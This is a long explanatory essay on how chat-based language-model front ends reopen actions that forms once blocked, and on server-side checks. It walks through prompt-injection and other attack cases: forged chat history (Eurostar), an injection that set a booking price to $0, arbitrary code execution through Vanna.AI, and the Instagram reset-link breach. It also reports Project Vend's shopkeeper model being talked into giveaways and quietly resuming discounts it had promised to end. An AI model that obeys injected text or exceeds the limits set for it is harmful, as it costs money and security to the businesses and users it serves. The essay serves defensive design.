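# How Natural-Language Interfaces Remove Constraints That Forms, Templates and Fixed Workflows Enforced

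## What a form enforces and what a chat box does not

A user interface is how a person tells a program what to do. In business software it has mostly been a form (a page of fields, menus and buttons), a template (a text with a few blanks) or a fixed workflow (a series of screens in a set order). Shops take returns and banks take transfers this way, and their employees use the same kind of screens to look up a customer or issue a voucher.

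Many companies now put a language model in that place. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, and it can work with a request in whatever words the customer chooses. A *language front end* is a language model that turns a user's free text into replies or actions in a software system. A support chatbot that can issue refunds is one example.

A form collects information and also rules out every request it has no field or button for. Often nobody has written those rules down anywhere else. When a chat box replaces the form, some of the excluded requests become possible again.

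### What an ordinary form rules out

Take an online shop's refund page. The customer signs in, and the page lists two recent orders. The customer picks an order, picks one of four reasons (damaged, wrong item, late, changed my mind), picks one of two payout methods (the original card or store credit), reads a summary and presses a button. That small page restricts at least seven things:

1. The permitted values. There are four reasons, and the customer cannot enter a fifth.
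2. The available actions. The page can request a refund. It cannot change a delivery address or close an account, because it has no button for either.
3. The wording of replies. Whatever the customer does, the page answers in sentences that someone at the shop wrote beforehand.
4. The separation of data from commands. If the page has a comment box, the comment reaches the server as a comment, and no sentence in it can set off a payment (barring bugs such as SQL injection, where a database runs typed text as a command).
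5. The order of steps. Sign-in comes before the summary, and the summary comes before the button.
6. Whose records are in reach. The menu lists this customer's orders and nobody else's.
7. The moment of commitment. No money moves until the customer presses the button, and pressing it is unmistakably a decision.

Browsers have many of a form's constraints built in. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, a chapter of the standard that defines web pages, lists the ways a field's content can fail: a required value is missing, an email address has the wrong syntax, a text is too long or too short, or a number is too low, too high or off the permitted step. If someone types the word "three" into a field that expects digits, the field's value doesn't change. The destination is also fixed, because the browser sends the submitted fields to the one address that the page's author wrote into the form.

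These constraints apply only to someone using the form, and the server can still receive requests that break them. The same standard warns that "Servers should not rely on client-side validation", and describes the browser's checks as an aid to the user with no security function. MDN's *Using HTML form validation and the Constraint Validation API*, a reference page for web developers, explains that anyone can edit the page with the browser's developer tools or write a request by hand without opening the form. The remedy is a *server-side check*, which the system that carries out the action runs on each request, whichever interface it came through. A shop that wrote its checks on both sides loses much less when it removes the form. If the shop relied on the page, it has a gap in its checks that it may well not know about, because the page kept ordinary customers from running into it.

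### One request, from text to reply

Suppose the shop replaces the refund page with a chat box, and a customer writes that the blender came with a cracked jug and asks for a refund.

1. The shop's application sends the model the customer's message, the shop's own instructions and a *tool schema*, which is the declaration of which tool calls exist and what types and values their arguments may take.
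2. The model produces a *tool call*: a structured request, with a name and arguments, by which a model asks software to do something. Here the name might be `issue_refund`, and the arguments an order number, a reason, an amount and a destination.
3. The application's code reads the call and passes it to the shop's server. Some developers put an *enforcement gate* at this point, meaning ordinary code between the model and its tools that refuses calls which break a stated rule.
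4. The server runs whatever checks it has, pays or refuses, and returns a result.
5. The application gives that result to the model, which either makes another call or writes the reply that the customer sees.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a request, and ordinary code carries it out. The model receives the tool's schema and the results, but never the code. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a developer guide that mentions refunds for lost orders as a possible tool, describes the same loop.

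A *hard constraint* is a rule that software enforces whatever the model outputs, so it can't be broken as long as the software is correct. For example, a shop's server can reject any refund above the price of the order. A *soft constraint* is a rule that the model is told or trained to follow but may break. If the shop writes "never refund more than the price of the order" into the model's instructions, that rule is a soft constraint. Even if the model follows it in every conversation the shop tests, an excessive refund is still possible.

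A schema can also be a hard constraint if the vendor enforces it through constrained decoding, which blocks any token (a fragment of text) that would break a given grammar or schema during generation. OpenAI offers a strict mode that guarantees the arguments of a call will match a supported schema. The guarantee covers only what the schema specifies, so if the schema defines the destination only as text, any account number will match.

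### Older chatbots had a form underneath

Chatbots that act on typed requests existed long before this machinery and caused less trouble of this kind. They usually had a classifier that sorted each message into one of a fixed list of *intents*, such as "refund" or "opening hours", and a second step that extracted the *slots*, the details that the intent required, such as a date or an order number.

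An undated essay by Explosion, a maker of language-processing software, compares handling a request in words to handling a mouse click. A graphical program looks up which button the cursor's coordinates fall on. A text program first turns the words into coordinates, then does the same lookup. The essay's toy application can show the weather, show the calendar, call the user's mother or tell a joke. However the user phrases a request, the application does one of those four things or nothing. The essay gives Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as a larger example. When someone said "Tell my mother I love her", Siri filled in a text-message command with a recipient and a message.

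A bot that can only trigger a program's existing functions often misunderstands people, but the worst it can do is trigger the wrong function. Explosion concluded in its essay that a language interface adds no expressive power to a program unless developers turn the user's words into code and run it, and advised against doing so.

That conclusion still holds for a language front end whose tool schema copies the old menus, but many front ends don't copy them. Their tools accept free-form values where the menu had four entries, one message can trigger a series of calls in an order no designer specified, and the model writes its replies instead of picking them from a list. Some tools drop the hidden form altogether. The Explosion essay called it "insane" for an assistant to operate a phone the way its owner does, but Anthropic now publishes ready-made schemas that let a model run shell commands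 (typed instructions to the operating system) or operate a desktop or a browser.

### Instructions from people with no authority to give them

A form also makes clear whose request it is, because the customer fills it in and text in a product review or a courier's note cannot submit it. A language model, by contrast, receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any documents it looks up as one run of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, identifies this as the weakness, writing that these models "combine the data and instruction channels".

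*Untrusted text* is text written by someone who is not entitled to decide what the system does. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions the writer had no authority to give. In the direct form, the writer is the user, such as a customer who persuades the refund assistant to make a payment that only a supervisor may approve. In the indirect form, the writer is a third party, and the model processes the text as part of its task, in an email, a web page or the courier's note. The customer may have done nothing wrong, and NIST points out that the customer is often the one harmed. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most people assumed that the attacker had to be the one typing. They showed that it worked against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat, and argued that such applications blur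 the line between data and instructions.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, defines prompt injection more loosely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's August 2026 list counts any input that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, whether the user is legitimate or malicious. This includes a customer whose odd phrasing merely confuses the bot. The narrower definition excludes that customer because the shop has a misunderstanding to fix, not a question of authority.

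Practitioners ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's top ten list for the third year running. OWASP acknowledges that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone, and says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, which keeps clear cases out of public databases. That may be right, but the count would look the same if attackers had so far found easier targets.

Prompt injection lets an attacker choose among the actions the server will already carry out, but it does not add new ones. NIST and OWASP therefore both recommend assuming that the model will at some point output what an attacker wants, and designing the system to limit what that output can reach.

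### Counting the reopened actions

Simple set notation can describe how much a chat box can reach that the form could not. The notation is meant only for comparing different products and is not an established measure from the security literature.

Let F be the set of actions that the old form can submit, T the set that the tool schema allows, and S the set that the server accepts. A *reopened action* is one that the old form could not request but that the tool schema allows and the server accepts. It lies in both T and S and outside F:

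R = (T ∩ S) \ F

The three sets can be compared only if an action is described in the same terms in each. For the refund, those terms are the order, the reason, the amount and the destination. The old page had no field for the amount because the shop's code filled in the full price, but the description must include the amount because the new tool makes it a choice.

The page offers 2 orders, 4 reasons and 2 payout methods, so F contains 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 submissions. Suppose the tool keeps the four reasons but takes the order number, amount and destination as free values. With eight-digit order numbers and amounts from $0.01 to $999.99, the schema allows about 40 trillion different calls for each destination, and the destination can be any account a person can type.

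Most of those calls fail because most possible order numbers don't match an order. Whether the others succeed depends on what the server checks. Suppose the shop has 50,000 refundable orders with an average price of $30, and this customer's two orders cost $40 and $25. Suppose also that the server's programmers expected requests only from the refund page, so they had it check only that the order exists and that the amount does not exceed its price. The table starts with those two checks and adds one more at a time.

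| Checks in force | Refund calls that succeed |
|---|---|
| The order exists, and the amount is at most its price | 600 million for each destination |
| The order also belongs to the signed-in customer | 26,000 for each destination |
| The destination is also the original card or store credit | 52,000 in all |
| The amount is also the full price | 16 |

The last row is the old form again, and R is empty. One row up, R holds 51,984 actions, all of them partial refunds on the customer's own order, to a payout method the shop already offered. The shop might welcome these, since a customer who would happily keep the blender for $10 back had no way to propose it on the old form. But in the first row, R includes refunding a stranger's order to an arbitrary account. The size of R measures how many actions the form excluded automatically and somebody now has to consider, not how dangerous those actions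 are.

The model's instructions don't change any of the numbers in the table. A soft constraint can make a reopened action rare, perhaps very rare, but the action stays in R until someone narrows the schema or adds a check. When an earlier menu has already settled which order the customer means, OpenAI's guide recommends narrowing the schema by removing the order argument from the refund tool and having the application's code supply the order. A server-side check takes more work in some systems, but it also covers every other route to the server.

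Even before chat boxes, anyone who could write a web request by hand could reach actions that the server accepted but the form did not offer. With a language front end, an ordinary sentence may be enough to reach them. That kind of gap played a part in the breach of Instagram's account recovery.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a related problem, "excessive functionality", where a model's tools include functions the system does not need. In its example, a developer wants a model to read documents and installs an extension that can also modify and delete them. Excessive agency, the broader category, rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. OWASP compares the tools with what the system is for, which people can argue about. R is easier to check because it compares them with what the old form could do, which is possible to look up.

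R covers only actions. A chatbot with no tools has an empty T and therefore no reopened actions, but it can still tell a customer something the company never approved. Thought Eddies' May 2026 blog post *Chatbots are not input validation* gives a small example. It starts with a delivery-speed picker that offers three choices: one day, two days, or no rush. It then replaces the picker with a chatbot that asks the same question and lists the same three answers. The user ignores them and asks for FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's programming exercise, and the chatbot writes the program. After a fix, the chatbot declines the request and steers the user back to delivery dates.

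Neither version sends a package to the wrong place. If the only tool accepts one of three speeds, T equals F and R is empty. But the shop no longer controls the chatbot's replies, and having the model refuse is a soft constraint. The post also considers putting the clickable picker inside the chat message, but objects that the text box remains below it, so the developer still has to handle anything a user might type. It recommends building the picker without the chatbot.

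### Why companies switch anyway

That is surely right for three delivery speeds, but less obviously so for the screens that office workers use all day. *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), from the payments and commerce trade publication PYMNTS, gives an example. Customer service advisers at the cosmetics company used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code. Now they type a request, and the code arrives in about a minute. Across 25 North American brands, the average time to handle a case fell by 64%, from seven minutes to about two and a half.

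Savings like that explain most of chat's appeal, and chat also takes little work to build. In *When Words Cannot Describe*, a 2024 essay on interface design, Piras observes that a language model already takes in text and produces text, so a chat window is the least work for a designer or engineer to ship. Piras adds that the work saved can be lost later if the window does not suit the task. Even Explosion, skeptical about most uses of language interfaces, made an exception for complicated forms with many fields that people seldom fill in, and a 15-screen procedure sounds like one of those.

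Still, a designer could have put a menu, a limit or a confirmation on any of the 15 screens. Some screens probably only slowed the work down. Others may have capped the size of the discount or recorded who approved it, and a company that replaces them all with one typed request has to find out which were which. The L'Oréal adviser is also an easy case, because the adviser is an employee whom the company already trusts with discount codes. The company has been more careful with shoppers. The agent on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites verifies the shopper, looks up live tracking data and answers questions about the order using only preapproved language.

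## Checks that existed only on the form

A company most easily loses a constraint that only its web page enforced. Web developers knew about this weakness long before anyone replaced a page with a language model, because it was common in the first online shops.

### Prices that the customer could edit

Many early shopping cart programs put each item's price in a hidden field, a part of a form that the browser submits without displaying. The shop had the price on its own server, but the server charged whatever price the browser sent back. The page gave ordinary shoppers no way to change the price, but someone could lower it by editing a copy of the page.

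ISS X-Force's *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications* (2000), an alert from a security company's research team, identified eleven cart programs with this flaw. Some also let customers change hidden discount fields, and some took the price from the link the customer clicked. The team told shops to compare the price on every order with their own database, but warned that a shop charging cards in real time might not be able to do this before the payment went through. Eight of the eleven vendors had changed their software by the time the alert came out. In eWeek's *E-Commerce Insecurity*, the head of Sanctum estimated that a third of all shopping carts had the problem, though Sanctum sold security software, so the estimate may be high. The article also says that many shops didn't know they were vulnerable, in some cases because outside contractors had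 built their sites.

Some of the defenses still relied on information from the browser. In May 2000 someone reported a hidden price field in Cart32, one of the eleven programs, and Levy (2000) wrote on the Bugtraq security mailing list that the vendor seemed not to have learned from the February alert. Form (2000) replied that a shop could avoid the problem with a setting that accepted orders only from pages on its own web domains. But the browser also reports which page an order came from, and ISS X-Force had already warned that a customer could change that too. The alert pointed to a sounder method, in which the server computes a checksum from the form's data and a secret key before and after submission, so that any edit can be detected. A simpler method is for the server to ignore the submitted price and look up the correct one.

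MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a standard catalog of software weaknesses, describes the general problem of a server that relies on the client (the user's browser or app) for a mechanism meant to protect the server. In its example, a program has one command for logging in and another for changing an address. The client sends the second command only after the login succeeds. The server does not check that it did, so it will change an address for anyone whose client skips the login.

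The mistake is still common. GCVE's entry *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security* lists 285 vulnerabilities that refer to it. One, from October 2026, is in a product whose server did not properly check who was allowed to schedule certain operations.

### The Instagram account-recovery breach

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credited AI with making account recovery faster and simpler, and said the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. In March 2026, Meta began a global rollout of an AI support assistant on both services (Meta, 2026). Meta advertised that the assistant could act for people, for instance by resetting a password, while traditional help centers point them to articles. According to Meta's product page *Customer support*, the assistant could also change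 contact information, and the company had started offering it to some people who were locked out of their accounts. Those people are hard to serve safely because they can't sign in, so the system has to establish who they are in some other way.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in High Touch Support, an "AI-assisted" tool that helped people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. They could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system should have refused if the address they gave was not the one on the account, but it did not check this properly and sent the link to the address they gave. Whoever received it could set a new password.

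According to the Maine Attorney General's public listing (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people and began on April 17, 2026, 44 days before Meta discovered it on May 31. Hackers briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the Space Force's most senior enlisted member.

20,225 is an upper bound. SecurityWeek explains that Meta counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives the figure as "at least" 20,225, which presents it as a lower bound instead. But the upper bound depends on Meta's start date, April 17. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* relays a report that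 people on the messaging service Telegram had discussed the flaw since March. If anyone used it before April 17, the count may leave out some victims.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to the owner's phone, protected the accounts that had it. Engadget reported that attackers could request resets for those accounts but could not take them over. The server checks the second factor at login in the same way, no matter how the password was changed.

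On the day it discovered the breach, Meta turned off the support tool and canceled every reset link that the faulty route had produced. It put the affected accounts behind a security checkpoint and told their owners to choose new passwords. It also promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures across its platforms. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of further attacks after Meta announced a fix. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated June 12, Meta told users that it had fixed the bug.

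### Whether anyone tricked the chatbot

Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that hackers had learned to "trick" Meta's bot into resetting passwords. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted in the article, compared the bot to human support staff who are conned into handing over an account. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path".

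The two explanations suggest different fixes. If hackers persuaded the chatbot to break a rule, a model that is harder to persuade would help. If the software behind the chatbot failed to compare the addresses, even a model that followed every rule would have sent the same links, because a thief's request for a reset link can look just like an owner's. The title of the first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, fits Meta's explanation better than the word "trick" does, since asking takes no persuasion. Under either explanation, the missing check mattered more than the chatbot's judgment, because with a working comparison the server would have refused the bad requests even if the chatbot had passed on every request it received.

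However, Meta had a reason to place the fault outside an AI product it was promoting, and "functioned as intended" is a weak defense of a tool that let a stranger choose where someone else's reset link was sent. Descriptions of what the system did also differ. According to Krebs on Security, a video by the hackers showed the bot linking a new email address to the account and sending a one-time code there. Meta described only a reset link sent to an address that did not belong to the account. Changing an account's contact details and misdirecting one message are different actions that need separate checks.

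It is also unclear how Instagram's ordinary reset page worked. Its server code may have compared the addresses, and the support tool may have bypassed that comparison. Or the page may have had no box for a new address and always used the one on file, so programmers didn't need to write a comparison until the support tool arrived. In that case, the breach is a pure example of a check that existed only on the form. The flaw could also have been in code that both routes shared. Meta's promise to fix the check "in the Instagram recovery entry point" suggests that some check existed and failed, but one phrase in a lawyer's letter is weak evidence.

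### Hidden fields inside the chat window

A chat window is part of a web page, so its developers can repeat the shopping cart mistake. The model does not retain earlier turns, so the application has to send it the conversation so far with each new message. If the browser stores that conversation and sends it back, the user can edit it just like a hidden form field.

The train operator Eurostar built its chatbot this way. In *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, Willing (2025) described a test of the chatbot by the security firm Pen Test Partners. The server signed messages that passed its content filter but verified only the newest signature, so a visitor could alter earlier messages undetected. The tester got the bot to reveal its instructions and the name of the underlying model. The server also accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages.

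No customer data leaked. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws, and it says in City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* that it had never connected the bot to customer accounts. The developer mldangelo, who works on a tool for testing language models, objected that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. A visitor who gets past the filter of a help bot with no tools can do little more than change the text it produces.

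That is a fair assessment of the harm, because the bot Pen Test Partners tested had no privileged actions to take. But the same developer agrees that trusting the browser matters once a model has such actions, and the chatbots on some small websites now do. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 ready-made chatbot plugins. Eight of them, used on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking its integrity. A visitor could forge messages that appeared to come from the site's developer, which made attempts to elicit unintended behavior three to eight times as effective. Many of the chatbots the team studied already had tools, including custom ones for tasks such as looking up orders. The makers of the most widely used plugin fixed it after the team reported the problem. As with the shopping carts, a site can keep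 the data on the server or verify all of it when it returns.

### If anyone could already send the request

A security engineer might say that forms never enforced anything, since people could always bypass them by writing requests to the server by hand. If a server lets someone refund a stranger's order, the fault is in the server and has been there since it went online. Replacing the form with a chat box doesn't change the server's rules.

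However, different people now run into the fault, and most of them are honest. For example, a customer whose old card has expired might ask the refund assistant to pay into a new bank account. The old page offered only the original card or store credit, so this customer would have had to phone. If the shop makes 20,000 refunds a year and one customer in 200 asks for something like this, the server gets 100 requests a year that the page would never have sent. A server with no rule about where refunds can go would pay all of them, and would also pay a thief who made the same request.

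The old skill barrier was low. Editing a saved web page in 2000 took little training, and one skilled person can write a script for a thousand others. Instructions for the Instagram method spread on Telegram, as a script would have. But a user has to find and run a script, while typing a sentence into the official support chat takes no preparation.

The objection also assumes that outsiders could already reach the server. Companies often have internal systems that accept requests only from the company's own machines. A chatbot's tool calls come from those machines, sometimes with wider permissions than any customer has. Connecting a chatbot to such a system can therefore expose the system to people who could not have reached it by writing their own requests. This may have happened at Instagram. Meta wrote that disabling the support tool removed the vulnerable code path from production, which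 suggests that the tool was the way in.

The shop also loses a warning signal. MITRE points out that checks in the browser help to detect intruders, because a request that the form should have blocked may well be an attack. On the refund page, a request with a reason other than the four listed would be suspicious. After the switch to chat, unusual values arrive every day because some customers have unusual problems and the model misreads some messages, so an unusual value is much weaker evidence of an attack.

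### Checking where the action happens

Security engineers have had a principle for this since the 1970s. Under *complete mediation*, the system checks every access to every object for authority, including access through rarely used routes such as recovery and maintenance. This requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. In the refund example, the server has to take the customer's identity from the sign-in session. If the model supplies the customer number as an argument instead, the server will compare the order with whatever number the model wrote.

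The check also has to be in the right place. MITRE recommends managing trust centrally, especially in systems with many channels, so that a programmer is less likely to leave a check out of one code path. Such an omission closely matches Meta's description of its own bug. For a password reset, the comparison belongs in the function that sends the link, since every page, app and support tool has to call it. The function could also take no email address and look up the one on file, so that no caller, human or model, can supply a wrong one.

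However, a strict match also locks out people who have lost their email account along with their Instagram account, until they prove who they are in another way. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security said that recovering a valuable account could take weeks. A company that adds the check has to give these people another way to prove their identity, or accept that they will wait.

When no rule covers a request, it is safer for the server to refuse it. Customers who are wrongly refused will complain within days, but a wrongly approved request may go unreported for a long time, because the people who benefit don't complain and the people who lose may not know why. Meta, for example, took 44 days to discover its bug.

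### An inventory of the refund page

Before a company removes a form, someone can list its elements and check where else the system enforces each one's rule. This requires reading the page's source code, because hidden fields and scripts don't appear on the screen. The list also needs to include inputs that the form leaves out, such as a box for the amount.

Suppose the refund page disables its button 30 days after delivery or once the shop has refunded the order, and makes customers wait a minute between requests. The server still checks only that the order exists and that the refund is no more than the order's price.

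| Element of the old page | Rule it held | Check the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of orders | Customers refund only their own orders | The order's owner is the signed-in customer |
| Two payout buttons | Money goes to the original card or store credit | Accept only these two choices, and look up the card |
| No box for the amount | The refund is the full price | Take the amount from the order record |
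| Menu of reasons | There are four reasons | Accept only the four codes |
| Button gray after 30 days | Returns have a deadline | Compare the delivery date with today's date |
| Button gray after a refund | One refund per order | Look for earlier refunds on the order |
| One-minute wait | Requests come slowly | Count requests per customer |

The shop may decide not to restore every rule. The four reasons might exist only to keep the sales statistics tidy, in which case free text does no harm. If the shop wants to allow partial refunds, it has to rewrite two rows together. A server that only compares each amount with the price would approve three $20 refunds on a $40 blender and pay out $60. The server has to add the new refund to the earlier ones and compare the total with the price.

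A server's existing rate limit may need changing when a chatbot replaces a form. Suppose the server allows five refund requests an hour from each network address. When customers used the form, each request came from the customer's own connection. Now every request comes from the chatbot's single address, so the sixth customer in an hour gets an error. If someone exempts the chatbot to stop the complaints, requests made through it are no longer limited. Counting requests by signed-in customer avoids this.

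Some companies can't change the server because it is old or belongs to a supplier, but they can put the same checks in an enforcement gate between the model and its tools. The gate stops the chatbot from making a bad refund. The server still accepts almost anything through its other routes, and the next team to build an interface will have to know that.

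## Fixed choices, amounts and actions

A server-side check rejects a bad value after the model has written it. A company can also narrow the tool schema so that the model has fewer values to choose from. How far the company can narrow it depends on what each part of the old form became.

When a language model replaces a form, each button becomes a tool the model can call, and each menu becomes an argument to a tool. The model is limited to the menu's options if the developer copies them into the schema, but it can write any text if the developer declares the argument as plain text, which is quicker. Similarly, a control that let customers choose from one to eight guests becomes a number, a type that also allows 40 and -1.

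Read-only values are the easiest to get wrong. A booking page shows the price as text, so the page's designer never had to decide who may change it. But the price is also a field in the booking's database record, and a tool that updates bookings can often write to every field.

### A trip for $0

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test of this mistake. Tenable, a security company, used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents without programming, to make a booking assistant for a fictional travel business. The assistant could create, look up and update bookings, and Tenable gave it restrictive instructions. The update action was meant to let customers change their dates or number of guests, but it could also change the price. Tenable's researchers used a prompt injection to make the assistant change a price from $1,000 to $0. Unlike the car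 dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for one dollar, this assistant changed the stored price.

A model that resists injection better would have protected the price in more conversations, but an update tool that accepted only dates and a guest count would have protected it in all of them. Tenable recommends limiting writes to specific fields, even if a company has to restructure or split its data to do so. Here the prices could go into a separate table that the assistant can read but not change. Other programs that use the bookings would then have to change, and ordinary code would have to recalculate the price whenever a customer added a night.

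Tenable sells products for securing AI systems and chose this assistant's permissions itself, so the test doesn't measure how many real businesses have left a price open to change. Doing so is easy, however, because Copilot Studio is meant for people who don't program, and "update item" looks like a single permission.

### Talking a shopkeeper into discounts

Tenable's assistant had no reason to change prices, but setting them was part of the model's job in Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs. The experiment's shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, talked with customers on Slack and could change the prices at the checkout.

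Anthropic reported that employees persuaded the model to issue numerous discount codes. The model also let many people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It priced other metal cubes below cost because it hadn't looked up what they cost. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, the model announced a plan to end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, whereas a checkout page with its discount box removed stays that way until someone puts the box back.

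Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shop moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and the model got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions required the model to research price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Quoted prices and waiting times rose but were more realistic, and Anthropic counts these procedures among the changes that helped most. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

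Anthropic also added a second model, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The rules it announced included a minimum margin of 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. The executive turned down over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money in spite of the executive.

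It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because they overlapped and the staff had begun to tire of haggling. None of them put a hard limit on the selling price, although the inventory system held the cost of every item, which was enough to set one. With a 50% margin, the checkout could have refused to sell an item that cost the shop $15 for less than $30. The limit would have to apply to what the customer has paid after refunds and credits, because otherwise the shop could still give the item away by selling it for $30 and then refunding the $30.

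Anthropic left such limits out because it wanted to learn how a model behaves with this much freedom, and it deliberately added no new defenses. The one hard constraint it kept on spending was that the model had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to make every purchase.

Anthropic later lent the shopkeeper to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried both the early and the later setup. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they persuaded it to give away its entire stock, along with a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

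### Four action languages

Both models acted through tool calls with typed arguments. Developers can give a model less freedom than that, or much more. The table lists four *action languages* (notations in which a model can write its requests) from least to most permissive.

| Action language | What the model writes | What it can reach in a shop | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The name of a prepared action | "Send the link to my last order" | The list |
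| Typed call | A name and arguments | A refund for some order and amount | The schema and the server's checks |
| Database query | A statement in SQL, the usual database language | Every table that the database account may read or change | The database's permissions |
| General code | A Python program or shell commands | Files, network connections and other programs | The permissions of the machine's account, or a sandbox |

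A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which code can run with only the connections it needs.

Two worked examples in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) support this order. The first is an assistant that sorts the files on a computer. With a full shell, it could in principle do everything users might ask, but it might also delete many files by accident, even without an attacker. Asking the user to approve each command doesn't help much, because most people can't tell what the commands do. The second is an agent that answers questions from a database. Its SQL queries need a sandbox less than its Python code does, because SQL is a specialized language and databases have their own access rights.

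A tool's place in the table depends on what its arguments can make the system do. A tool with a single text argument named `query`, which the server runs as SQL, looks like a typed call but belongs in the third row. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even if a model may use only certain shell commands, such as `find`, careless handling of their arguments can still let an attacker run any code. If a programmer instead writes an SQL template with blanks for, say, a product and a month, the model can choose only those two values.

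Vanna.AI, a code library that lets people question a database in plain language, had a flaw that illustrates the bottom row. According to SC Media, the library sent the user's question to a language model, which wrote an SQL query, and then ran the query. To chart the results, it generated Python code for the charting package Plotly and ran that as well.

JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) reported the flaw, CVE-2024-5565. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail* (2024), a prompt injection could make the library run arbitrary Python code instead of the charting code. Charts were on by default, so an application was exposed if it passed outside input to the library's `ask` function and its developer had not turned charts off. Someone who could type a question about sales figures might therefore be able to run programs on the company's machine.

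Drawing a chart takes very few decisions. With six chart types and a different column for each axis, chosen from ten, a form could offer 6 × 10 × 9 = 540 charts. A typed call with three arguments could request any of them, but not a kind of chart that nobody had foreseen. A developer who wants to allow those too can run the generated code in a sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who cite the Vanna flaw, judge that a sandbox does not reduce what such an agent can do. But one risk remains, because the agent can still disclose data through the analysis and charts it is supposed to produce.

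### How constrained decoding works

A fixed list or a typed call restricts the model only if software rejects any output that doesn't match it. Constrained decoding does this as the model generates text.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding changes that step as follows:

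1. The software keeps track of the grammar state, meaning the point that the text has reached in the schema. In the refund call, the state might be "at the start of the reason".
2. From the state, it works out the set A of allowed tokens, which are those that can begin or continue a permitted value.
3. It applies a mask, which sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
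5. It picks a token, updates the state and starts over.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summing over all u in A, if t is in A

p′(t) = 0 otherwise

Suppose a customer returns the blender because the shop's page wrongly described it as dishwasher-safe. The schema allows four reasons: `damaged`, `wrong_item`, `late` and `changed_mind`. None of them fits. The probabilities for the first token of the reason might look like this:

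| First token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| misdescribed | 0.60 | 0 |
| wrong | 0.20 | 0.526 |
| changed | 0.12 | 0.316 |
| damaged | 0.05 | 0.132 |
| late | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| all others | 0.02 | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.38, so "wrong" now has a probability of 0.20 / 0.38, or 0.526, and is the most likely choice. The schema then permits only one continuation, which makes the reason `wrong_item`. That value is valid, but warehouse staff may now look for a packing mistake that never happened.

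The mask can also distort the choice among the permitted values, because it works on one token at a time. Suppose the model would have followed "wrong" with "_description" 90% of the time and with "_item" 10% of the time. Its probability for the whole value `wrong_item` is then 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02, compared with 0.12 for `changed_mind`, 0.05 for `damaged` and 0.01 for `late`. Choosing among the four complete values in those proportions would produce `wrong_item` 10% of the time, but masking token by token produces it 53% of the time, because the software has already selected "wrong" when the mask rules out "_description".

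These numbers are deliberately extreme. A model normally has the schema in its input and puts most of its probability on permitted values, so the mask changes little. Shazal and Koen (2026), in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, write that schema violations are very rare in their tests with mid-sized and larger Claude models, but they still advise developers to add a retry. They also mention a setting that sends the arguments of a call to the screen token by token, which looks faster to the customer but skips the schema guarantee. A developer who turns it on replaces a hard constraint with a soft one, perhaps without meaning to. In the blender example, adding a fifth reason, `other`, would let the model answer truthfully.

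### What a valid value can still get wrong

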